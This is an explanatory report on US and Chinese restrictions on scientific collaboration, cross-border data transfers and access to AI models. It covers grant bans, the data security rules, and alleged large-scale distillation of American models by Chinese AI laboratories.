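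The ban is not yet in force. The NSF first included it in a wider draft of new grant rules, which drew more than 3,000 comments, and published a softer version on 28 October. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology thanked the agency for tying the ban to named lists and protecting scientists' right to attend international conferences (FASEB, 2026). But *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that research organisations still think the ban could complicate compliance and discourage useful collaborations. Comments closed on 27 November, and the NSF intends to apply the ban during the fiscal year that ends in September 2027.

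Since fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves any institution on its own list of foreign institutions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026). Congress required the list in Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law. The July 2026 edition names 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China and the rest in Russia and Iran, as The Week's *Pentagon wants colleges to examine their ties to foreign institutions* reports.

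On 17 August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities, including Harvard and MIT, to review their ties to listed institutions and to successors of the Chinese-funded Confucius Institutes by the end of the month. Universities that did not comply could lose future federal research funding. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the council had helped to write the first list and that most of its members had since moved away from the institutions on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026).

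All 30 universities complied. In October the Pentagon announced more than 80 "termination-related actions", in a release reprinted as The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. Some of these actions were precautionary and involved partners not on the list, so universities went further than the list required. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026) notes that neither of the outlets it drew on reported how many were precautionary, so the total cannot show whether Spreitzer was right. The Pentagon has not announced that any of the 30 will lose funding, but it has warned that it will keep checking.

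The broadest proposal came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that writes the general rules for federal grants. On 29 May 2026 it proposed to bar all grant recipients from using federal money to collaborate with "covered" foreign countries and entities, a category that includes foreign adversaries. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, notes that, unlike the Wolf Amendment, the proposal would cover many countries besides China, as well as multinational projects. A physics collaboration with a thousand members could become off limits to American grant holders because a few members worked in Beijing. An exception would require a law or the approval of a political appointee.

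Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, argues that the proposal would also weaken the protection that began with NSDD-189. The export rules do not treat research as fundamental if the researchers have accepted restrictions for national security reasons. If a ban on certain partners counts as such a restriction, a laboratory with a federal grant might need licences for foreign students who need none today. The Commerce Department could avoid this by interpreting the exemption to depend on whether scientists are free to publish, but the group is right that the wording is unclear.

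A temporary spending law signed on 2 September bars the OMB from completing the rule, or a similar one, until 11 December. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law* (2026). These votes show little about lawmakers' views on China, because the law also kept the government open and the proposed rule would give political appointees power over grants in every field. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected mainly to that power, as Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming* describes.

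In early December it was unclear whether the block would continue. The administration was preparing for another temporary spending law to run until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), and scientific societies were asking Congress to renew the block in it. The NSF has withdrawn its plan to match the OMB's proposal, according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026), and FASEB says the agency will consider any such changes only after the government-wide rules are final.

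### What happened to the research

The best study of the earlier restrictions is *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang. It tracks the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compares how output changed after 2018 for scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China before the NIH investigations began and for those whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. Because everyone in the sample worked internationally, anything that hurt international science in general should have affected both groups.

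The scientists with Chinese co-authors fell behind. The gap was modest in the number of papers and clearer once citations were taken into account. It was widest in fields that had received more NIH money and had worked more with China, as one would expect if the investigations were responsible. In interviews, scientists described avoiding Chinese partners and becoming more cautious about new projects.

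The study cannot separate the effect of the NIH letters from the effects of the China Initiative, the trade war and tighter visa rules, which began at about the same time. China also kept its borders closed for longer than most countries during the pandemic, which would have hurt collaborations with China more than those with, say, Germany. The pandemic cannot explain any gap that had opened by 2019, but it may have added to the later one.

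*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. US policy, which was meant to slow Chinese science, reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 percent. It had no visible effect on average productivity in China, even though scientists there had begun to cite American work much less.

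An average over all scientists does not prove that the restrictions failed, because it would miss the small number of militarily useful projects that their supporters want to protect.

Joint papers have also declined, but less than some accounts suggest. The NSF counted roughly 60,000 papers a year with authors in both countries at the peak around 2020, and somewhat fewer by 2022. China was still the most frequent foreign partner of American scientists, and at the peak about a quarter of their international papers had a coauthor in China. *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) describes collaboration as at a historic low, which fits the political mood better than these counts, since the two countries produced only a few thousand joint papers a year at the start of the century.

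Some of the decline also reflects a change in the affiliations scientists list on their papers. A paper by one person with posts in Boston and Shanghai counts as a US-China collaboration. *Nature* reported in 2022 that the number of authors who listed affiliations in both countries had dropped by more than 20 percent in three years. Some had given up a second job, while others may only have stopped listing it, and the two cases look the same in publication data.

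### Is the risk worth the cost?

The main argument for limits is that China's armed forces benefit from joint research. Chinese policy encourages civilian universities to share technology with the military, and several of the listed universities exist largely to serve the defence industry. In 2018 Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007, some of whom hid their affiliation. A House committee reported in 2025 that its staff found about 1,400 recent papers in which Pentagon-funded researchers worked with Chinese partners, and that more than half involved organisations tied to China's defence research. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, called the NSF ban "commendable and commonsense" (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged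 Chinese institutions*).

A joint paper is weak evidence of a leak, because the Chinese military can read published research whoever wrote it. The stronger argument for limits is that people who work together share practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as how to grow a difficult crystal or which experiments failed. A country that lacks this knowledge can lose years, as Britain did with its reactors. But no one has measured how much of it is shared through university projects. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded in 2019 that the scale of the problem was poorly defined, and recommended keeping NSDD-189 and enforcing disclosure rules.

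Disclosure is also the usual answer to the complaint that China diverts American grants. R&D World reports that, according to the FBI, Chinese talent programmes let scientists keep their American jobs, and with them access to unpublished data and federal money. Lieber's contract shows that the programmes could pay large sums. A researcher paid by two governments for the same hours is cheating one of them, whatever the subject. This justifies checking researchers' contracts, and since 2022 the law has barred participants in the worst programmes from federal research awards. Double payment is a much weaker reason to stop an American who has disclosed everything from working with a colleague in China.

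Opponents also argue that the United States now has more to learn from China than it did when the Wolf Amendment passed. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranked China first in 66 of 74 technologies by its share of the most cited papers. Chinese authors cite one another heavily, which inflates the ranking somewhat, but the lead is too wide for that to explain all of it. A recent paper by the Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson on quantum spin liquids, an unusual state of matter, depended on computing resources from collaborators in China, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025). Kivelson also goes to conferences in Beijing to hear about experiments still under way.

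Supporters of the bans can point out that Americans are still free to read Chinese papers, and Flynn and colleagues found that they cite them as much as before. Opponents make a similar argument about leaks, that the Chinese military can read published American research anyway. Both arguments are weaker if the valuable knowledge passes between people who work together, because ending collaboration then deprives both countries of some of it. Which side loses more depends on the field. A narrow ban makes sense where American laboratories are well ahead, such as in the design of advanced chips, but where China leads, a ban mostly protects its lead. The 2026 measures cannot make this distinction because they sort partners by institution and hardly at all by field.

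Losing scientists may harm the United States more than losing joint projects. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The scientists who felt worst may have been the most likely to respond, and considering leaving doesn't mean someone will leave. Most Chinese citizens who earn science doctorates in the United States still live there five years later. Even so, those who leave can be hard to replace. Charles Lieber, whose conviction was the most prominent of the China Initiative, moved to a full-time research post in Shenzhen in 2025.

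The lists of restricted partners are long and change often. Clear lists, which the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology had requested, should reduce scientists' fear of collaborating by letting them check whether a partner is allowed. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute tells its staff in its *General Research Security Requirements* that the NSF's letter refers to twelve lists, and strongly encourages them to consult its compliance office before starting or continuing any international collaboration. Universities have good reason to be this careful, because they would bear the penalty for a mistake, while the benefit of a successful project goes mostly to the scientist and the public.

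### China's own restrictions, and who has leverage

American officials also complain that China is less open than the United States, and a good deal of evidence supports them. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, cut many foreign subscribers off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. A revised counter-espionage law that year extended the definition of espionage to cover documents and data related to "national security and interests". The law did not define that phrase, so Chinese scientists cannot easily tell which exchanges with foreigners are safe.

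China also restricts travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, because the authorities feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain them and use them in negotiations. China is also recruiting from abroad, and in October 2025 it introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers that does not require a job offer.

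Chinese commentators mostly present the American measures as an abuse of lists written for other purposes. Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026) points out that one list restricts who can supply the US military and another covers telecommunications equipment. That is fair for those two lists, but the Pentagon's Section 1286 list specifically concerns research. Some Chinese experts expect the ban to create opportunities for China, according to Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*. Scholars at listed universities told the newspaper that their work with American institutions had already largely stopped.

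If the Chinese universities covered by the NSF's ban have little left to lose, the ban gives Washington almost nothing to bargain with. The American measures also include no demands that China could meet to have them lifted. They deny China access to American research, and the leverage they create is over American universities. The Pentagon got the universities it audited to end more than 80 collaborations in about two months because they had no substitute for federal research money, while a Chinese university that loses an American partner can turn to other countries or to its own government.

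In one recent case, the United States bargained with China over research. The Biden administration let the two countries' 1979 science and technology agreement lapse in August 2024 while it negotiated new terms. In December 2024 China accepted a five-year renewal that covers only basic research between government agencies, excludes critical and emerging technologies, and adds protections for visiting researchers and data sharing. China's concessions were small, but it still wanted the agreement, and the United States could plausibly have walked away.

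## Rules on moving genomic, personal and industrial data across borders

The renewed science agreement between the United States and China does not cover the much larger stores of data that companies and hospitals hold. Until recently, no law stopped an American company from sharing lawfully collected personal information with a buyer overseas, according to Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfers Of American Personal Information Carry Heightened Regulatory, Litigation Risks* (2026).

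China has restricted exports of human genetic material since 1998, and in 2021 it extended its controls to data in general. The United States followed in 2025 with a rule that covers only data about people. China's rules also apply to industrial data, such as factory records and video from cars.

### The American data security rule

President Biden ordered the rule in February 2024, and it took effect under President Trump on 8 April 2025. The Department of Justice's *Data Security*, the programme's official page, describes the measures as "effectively export controls". They apply to six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. They also apply to "covered persons", who include people living in those countries, companies based there, and companies at least half owned by their governments or residents. Residence matters more than citizenship,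 so a Chinese engineer living in Ohio counts as an American under the rule, and a Russian living in France can usually buy data freely.

An American company may not sell or license large amounts of sensitive personal data to covered people or companies, a practice the rule calls data brokerage. It may hire a covered supplier, employ a covered person or accept a covered investor only if it follows security requirements, such as masking or encrypting the data. The Department of Justice's rule, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, sets a different threshold for what counts as a large amount of each type of data, counted over 12 months.

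| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a full profile of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

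The rule covers government-related data in any amount, including a single location record from a listed sensitive site and any sensitive data that a seller markets as being about soldiers or officials.

Suppose a Californian company sells DNA tests and holds the genomes of 5,000 American customers. A drug company in Shanghai offers to buy a copy to look for genes linked to diabetes. The sale would be illegal because the buyer is a covered person, the data exceeds the 100-person threshold, and the payment makes the deal data brokerage. Removing the customers' names would not help, because the rule also applies to anonymised and encrypted data. Selling in small batches would not help either, since 60 genomes in March and 60 in September add up to 120, still above the threshold.

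The Californian company could not pay a Shanghai laboratory to store the genomes either. It could do this with health records if it met the security requirements, but the rule bans every such agreement that gives a covered person access to genomes in bulk, or to blood and tissue from which a laboratory could sequence them. The company may sell the genomes to a German firm if the contract forbids the firm to resell them to a covered buyer. If it learns that the firm has broken this term, it must tell the Justice Department within 14 days.

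The rule treats scientists more leniently. An American researcher can share genomes with a co-author in Beijing if neither side pays the other, but the exchange becomes illegal if a Chinese university gives the American a grant in return for the data.

### The NIH databases and enforcement

The rule exempts work done under a federal grant. An American hospital with a grant for genomic research could therefore give its patients' genomes to a Chinese laboratory without breaking the rule. Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025) explains that the exemption spares researchers from satisfying several agencies at once, and that Biden's order told the agencies that fund research to consider setting their own limits.

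The NIH acted just before the rule took effect, ending access to its controlled databases for institutions in the six countries on 4 April 2025 (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). These databases hold records that are too personal to publish, so scientists need the agency's approval to use them. The ban covered 21 databases and halted projects with collaborators in the six countries, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred* (2025). One of the databases holds cancer statistics that scientists in China had used heavily (Fierce Biotech, *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). In September 2025 the NIH also adopted a security policy for blood and tissue samples that researchers collect or use with its funding (NIH, 2025). Its data agreements require users to destroy their copies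 when a project ends, but the agency cannot easily check that users in China have done so.

To give companies time to adjust, the Justice Department said it would not prioritise civil cases before 8 July 2025 against those making a good-faith effort to comply (Orrick, 2025). The last requirements, including audits, took effect on 6 October (White & Case, 2026). Companies that break the rule now risk a civil penalty of $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and people who break it wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. The department does not appear to have announced a case so far.

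Private lawyers have moved faster, as National Law Review's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule* describes. The Justice Department's rule gives individuals no right to sue, so the lawyers rely on a federal wiretapping law. That law generally lets a website record its own exchanges with visitors, unless it does so to commit a crime or another wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending the records to China in breach of the rule is such a wrong. In February 2026 one plaintiff sued the American subsidiary of the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, alleging that trackers on its website sent data on more than 100,000 Americans to its parent company. Courts may reject this theory, but the threat of damages for every visitor gives companies a reason to be careful.

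In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission warned 13 data brokers about a 2024 law that bans them from transferring sensitive data to foreign adversaries, after finding that they offered information on who was in the armed forces. States have begun more than a dozen investigations or lawsuits over data going to China and other foreign parties, according to Mondaq's *State Enforcers Step Up Scrutiny Of Foreign Data Transfers*. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million under European privacy law in May 2025, mostly for letting staff in China see European users' data.

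### China's classes of data

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, sorts data by the harm that a leak would do to the country. The most sensitive class, core data, covers data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. Regulations from 2024 define the next class, important data, as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision or scale, whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The law left ministries and provinces to list what counts as important data. Many were slow, so companies often could not tell whether they held any.

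A company that wants to send important data abroad must pass a security review by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It also needs a review to send non-sensitive personal information on a million or more people in a year, or sensitive personal information, such as medical records, on 10,000 or more. The regulator looks at the purpose and size of the transfer, the recipient's safeguards and the laws of the recipient's country.

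By March 2025 the regulator had completed 298 reviews. It rejected seven of the 44 applications that involved important data, and approved 325 of the 509 items of important data in those applications. These figures leave out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal. They also come after the rules were relaxed in March 2024, when foreign companies were complaining and foreign investment was falling. Since then, companies have needed a review for important data only if an authority has told them they hold such data or has published a list of it.

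China defined "important data" for the car industry early. Since 2021 the category has included traffic flows around military sites, operating data from charging networks and video from outside a car that shows faces or number plates. Tesla, the American electric-car maker, opened a data centre in Shanghai that year to keep its Chinese data in China. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that China would not let the company send driving video abroad to train its software, and that the US government would not let it do the training in China. Tesla instead used videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet.

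The rules on human genetic resources, meaning human tissue and the genetic information in it, are older and stricter. Under regulations from 2019, foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese samples in China or send them abroad. A foreign drug company studying these samples needs a Chinese partner and, in most cases, government approval. The partner must take a real part in the work throughout and have access to all the data, and the two must share ownership of any patents. Since 2023, giving a foreign organisation the genomes of more than 500 Chinese people has also required a security review. In 2018 the science ministry published penalties against several organisations, including BGI, China's best-known sequencing company, and a Shanghai hospital. Both had worked with the University of Oxford without permission and sent some genetic information abroad over the internet.

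China has also made its ordinary records harder for foreigners to get. Wind, a financial data company in Shanghai, stopped giving many foreign users company registration records around the time that the academic database CNKI cut off many foreign subscribers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2023 that such limits were partly a response to American think-tank reports that used Chinese public records to study matters such as the army's purchases of AI technology.

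In October 2026 Beijing proposed to ban exports of AI models trained on core data, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

### Does access to data build capability?

The most careful evidence comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), a study of companies in China that make facial-recognition software. Police forces hire these companies to analyse surveillance video, and the companies can use the video, or algorithms trained on it, to build products for shops and other private customers. Some police forces have many more cameras than others, so some contracts come with much more data.

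The study compared 387 companies whose first police contract came from an area with an above-average number of cameras per person to 532 whose first contract came from an area with fewer. The money, prestige and political connections that come with a police contract should have helped both groups. The study counted the new software that each company registered with the government before and after its contract.

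Over three years, the companies with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2 percent over their pre-contract level. They also released about 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9 percent. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the contracts, and the result held after controlling for company size, age and funding. Allowing for statistical error, the commercial effect is probably between 0.8 and 2.9 products.

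The effect is fairly modest. Companies with data-poor contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the same period, so the extra data accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase among the data-rich companies. The study counts products but doesn't measure how well they worked, and it infers the amount of data from the number of cameras because the data each company received was not observable. Its records end in 2019, before developers trained large models on much of the public internet.

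Beraja and colleagues point out that extra government data would have no effect if companies could easily replace it with private data. In 2019 companies could not, because only the government had street video on that scale. Substitutes have improved since. In 2021 Microsoft researchers trained software entirely on computer-generated faces, and it located facial features about as accurately as software trained on photographs.

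A ban on data can hold back a rival's technology, but only where the rival has nothing similar to train on. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, learned from trillions of letters of genetic code. For safety reasons its developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model performs poorly on them, so a large model does not always make up for missing data. Tesla's use of internet video suggests that similar data can sometimes be a substitute, although Musk did not claim that it was as good as the company's own recordings.

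### Espionage, research advantage and bargaining

The American and Chinese rules are meant to prevent espionage, keep a research advantage and give each government something to bargain with. Critics object to each aim on the grounds that the other side can replace the data, keep the copies it already has or buy the data elsewhere. This objection is much stronger for some provisions than for others.

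The American limits on location data and government-related data mainly serve to prevent espionage, since intelligence services could otherwise buy such data. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) cites reporters at *WIRED* who bought phone location data from an American broker. They found signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel, a German air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons, and tracked some people to their homes. Researchers at Duke University, also cited by the department, bought records on American military personnel for as little as 12 cents each.

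A foreign intelligence service can still buy Americans' data through a company in a third country that breaks its promise not to resell. It can also steal the data. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers with taking the records of about 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-rating company. The ban on data brokerage also does not cover information that a foreign company collects directly from Americans through its own app. But the rule makes large purchases slower and riskier, and location data goes out of date as people change jobs, homes and phones. An intelligence service therefore needs a steady supply, so cutting off new data is useful even if the service keeps the data it already has.

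A person's genome stays largely the same for life, so a late ban on selling genomic data is much less useful. The ban on genomic deals and the NIH's restrictions mainly protect a research advantage, although a genome can also help identify a person or reveal an illness. Chinese scientists have other sources of genomic data. In April 2025, the month of the NIH's ban, *The Guardian* reported that about one in five successful applications to use UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million British volunteers, came from China. A joint project between Oxford and Chinese institutions has followed more than 500,000 Chinese adults since the 2000s.

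A threshold of 100 genomes looks too low for this aim, since a laboratory can already download thousands of genomes from public collections. The best argument for the low threshold is that the rule adds up sales only between the same seller and buyer, so with a threshold of 10,000, a Chinese company could legally build a huge collection by buying from dozens of small American sellers. The NIH's ban is harder to defend, because the agency already checked each project before granting access, and the ban also hurts Americans whose collaborators are in China. Yicai's *US access ban to biomedical data to hinder innovative intl cooperation projects* quotes experts who predicted damage to international projects in genetics and cancer research.

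China's limits on company records and its "core data" category mainly protect secrets, while its reviews of industrial data protect both secrets and domestic industry. Its genetic resource rules are the clearest case of using data to bargain. A foreign drug company gets access to Chinese patients, and in return its Chinese partner gets the data, experience and a share of the patents. China can obtain these terms because companies need living patients for clinical trials and cannot use copied data instead. Some illnesses also differ between populations. Mutations in the EGFR gene, which several lung cancer drugs target, occur in about half of East Asian patients with the most common form of lung cancer, but in less than a fifth of patients in Western countries. Companies can recruit in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan instead, which limits how much China can demand, but China has far more patients.

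The United States has not offered access to its data in exchange for concessions. The Justice Department could do so, because it can license deals that the rule would otherwise ban. But it has published no terms that China could meet to get off the list, and the NIH's notice contains none either.

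## AI developers, regional bans and copying through model outputs

The companies that build AI models have mostly decided for themselves who may use them, whereas governments set the terms for research grants and genomes. The best American models run in data centres that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can end access at any time, but customers keep the answers and can use them to train another model, a practice known as distillation. In 2026 American companies and security agencies accused China's leading AI developers of doing this on an industrial scale.

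### The bans and what they cost

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does not offer its products in China. In July 2024 it began blocking software in China from sending requests to its models, and Chinese competitors offered its former customers free credits to switch. The Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT and requires companies to register a chatbot before offering it to the public, so OpenAI gave up fewer potential customers than the size of the country suggests.

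Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, went further in September 2025. It announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it would refuse any customer more than half owned by companies based in China or another region it does not serve, wherever the customer operates. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore cannot buy Claude. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and help the intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that subsidiaries would build tools for the military, use Claude to improve their parents' models, and compete with American companies around the world, the last being as much a commercial concern as a security one.

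An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That was a few percent of its revenue, which was then running at about $5 billion a year. The absence of American products has also spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Each customer that moves to one of them strengthens China's alternative to American models. Like the US government's limits on research and data, the developers' bans set no terms for regaining access, so they win no concessions.

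### What distillation transfers

Researchers at Google introduced the best-known form of distillation in 2015. A small "student" model learned from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gave to every possible answer. After the words "the boat crossed the", a language model might give "river" 60 percent, "lake" 20 percent and "bay" 5 percent. A student trained on all these probabilities learns more from the sentence than one trained only on "river". Outside customers usually see only the words, so to distill a model they ask it many questions, keep the best answers and train their own model to produce similar ones.

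Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

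Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation cannot steal a whole model. That would require the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which fill a file of several terabytes. Someone who buys the model's answers does not get this file, and the answers do not reveal the model's internal design or how its developer runs it cheaply.

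How much a model learns from another model's answers depends on the size of the model being trained and on the skill being taught. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used answers from its R1 model to train smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on competition mathematics and on graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used for each word | Mathematics | Science |
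|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Very small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student model kept most of the teacher model's mathematical ability but lost much of its scientific knowledge. Guessing would score 25 percent on the science test, so the smallest student's score indicates rather little knowledge. A method for solving equations is apparently easier to transfer than a broad store of facts.

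Developers routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that several companies now train separate expert versions of one model, for example for mathematics and for programming, and then distil them into a single model. Developers mostly tolerate academics distilling their commercial models, as long as the results do not compete with them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, so the dispute with Chinese companies is over permission to distil.

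### The allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The laboratories mostly wanted help with programming, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories partly by matching technical records to the public profiles of their staff. It said MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

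The numbers grew over the summer. In June Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. In September it attributed campaigns to seven laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives its figures for five of them:

- Alibaba, more than 151 million exchanges from May to July
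- Moonshot, more than 23 million over the same three months
- DeepSeek, more than 12.1 million in 14 days in July
- Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, more than 3.4 million in 17 days
- Xiaomi, more than 400,000 in 20 days

The figures cover different periods, so they do not show how the companies rank. The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some activity twice. Some of the growth may also come from better detection.

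On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens, or word fragments, from American companies' models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' AI development. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models among the targets.

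The advisory lists four Claude models among those that DeepSeek distilled to train its V3 and R1 models, but all four came out after R1's release in January 2025. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, appeared in late September 2025, although the agencies date this activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025. After releasing R1, DeepSeek updated both models in 2025, and the agencies may mean those updates. But DeepSeek could not have used these Claude models to train the original R1, which first alarmed American investors.

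Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and accused Washington of politicising a normal technical and commercial issue. MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the ministry also warned that China would retaliate against any measures that used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July the ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, while describing distillation as common in both countries.

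Chinese officials were less absolute in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation for use in industry but do not instruct companies to distil American models. This makes it plausible that officials knew about any such distillation, but it is not evidence that they directed it.

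### How much of China's progress is copying?

Anthropic and the agencies counted exchanges and tokens but did not measure how much the Chinese models improved. Measuring that would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American models' answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

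CNAS nevertheless thinks the effect is significant, because capable companies in a cutthroat market would not run such large campaigns for nothing and because China's industry for expert-written training data is underdeveloped. But the campaigns show only that the companies expected the benefit to exceed the cost. Access was cheap compared with chips, so a modest benefit would have been enough.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has come closest to estimating how much computing power distillation saves. It compared distilled models with others of similar ability and concluded, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation might let a developer reach a given level with several times less computing power. But some Chinese companies have less than a tenth of their American rivals' computing power. Epoch AI's evidence also included cases in which developers distilled their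 own models or open-weight ones. Outsiders get less from distilling Claude or ChatGPT, because American companies try to hide the models' full reasoning.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated how much training data Anthropic's February figures represented in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That was enough to make a real difference, since the set of worked examples for the institute's fully open Olmo 3 model had 20 billion. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was negligible, but its 12.1 million exchanges in July have made that judgement out of date.

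By the same arithmetic, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Probably not all of this became training data. Anthropic says resellers mix distillation with unrelated requests, and the agencies found that MiniMax's staff also used Claude for ordinary programming.

Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial, because developers use a teacher model's answers mainly to get a model started on a new skill. After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems itself and training strengthens whatever worked. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts. Lambert's reason has since grown stronger, as reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the final performance. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important.

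*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, points out that DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without any starting examples. That version was less efficient and behaved oddly, but it learned to reason. Zyphra distils models itself, so it has an interest in defending the practice, but the essay's account of R1 matches what DeepSeek published.

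The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any impact. Both may be partly right, since a company can collect a great deal of data shortly before a release and use little of it.

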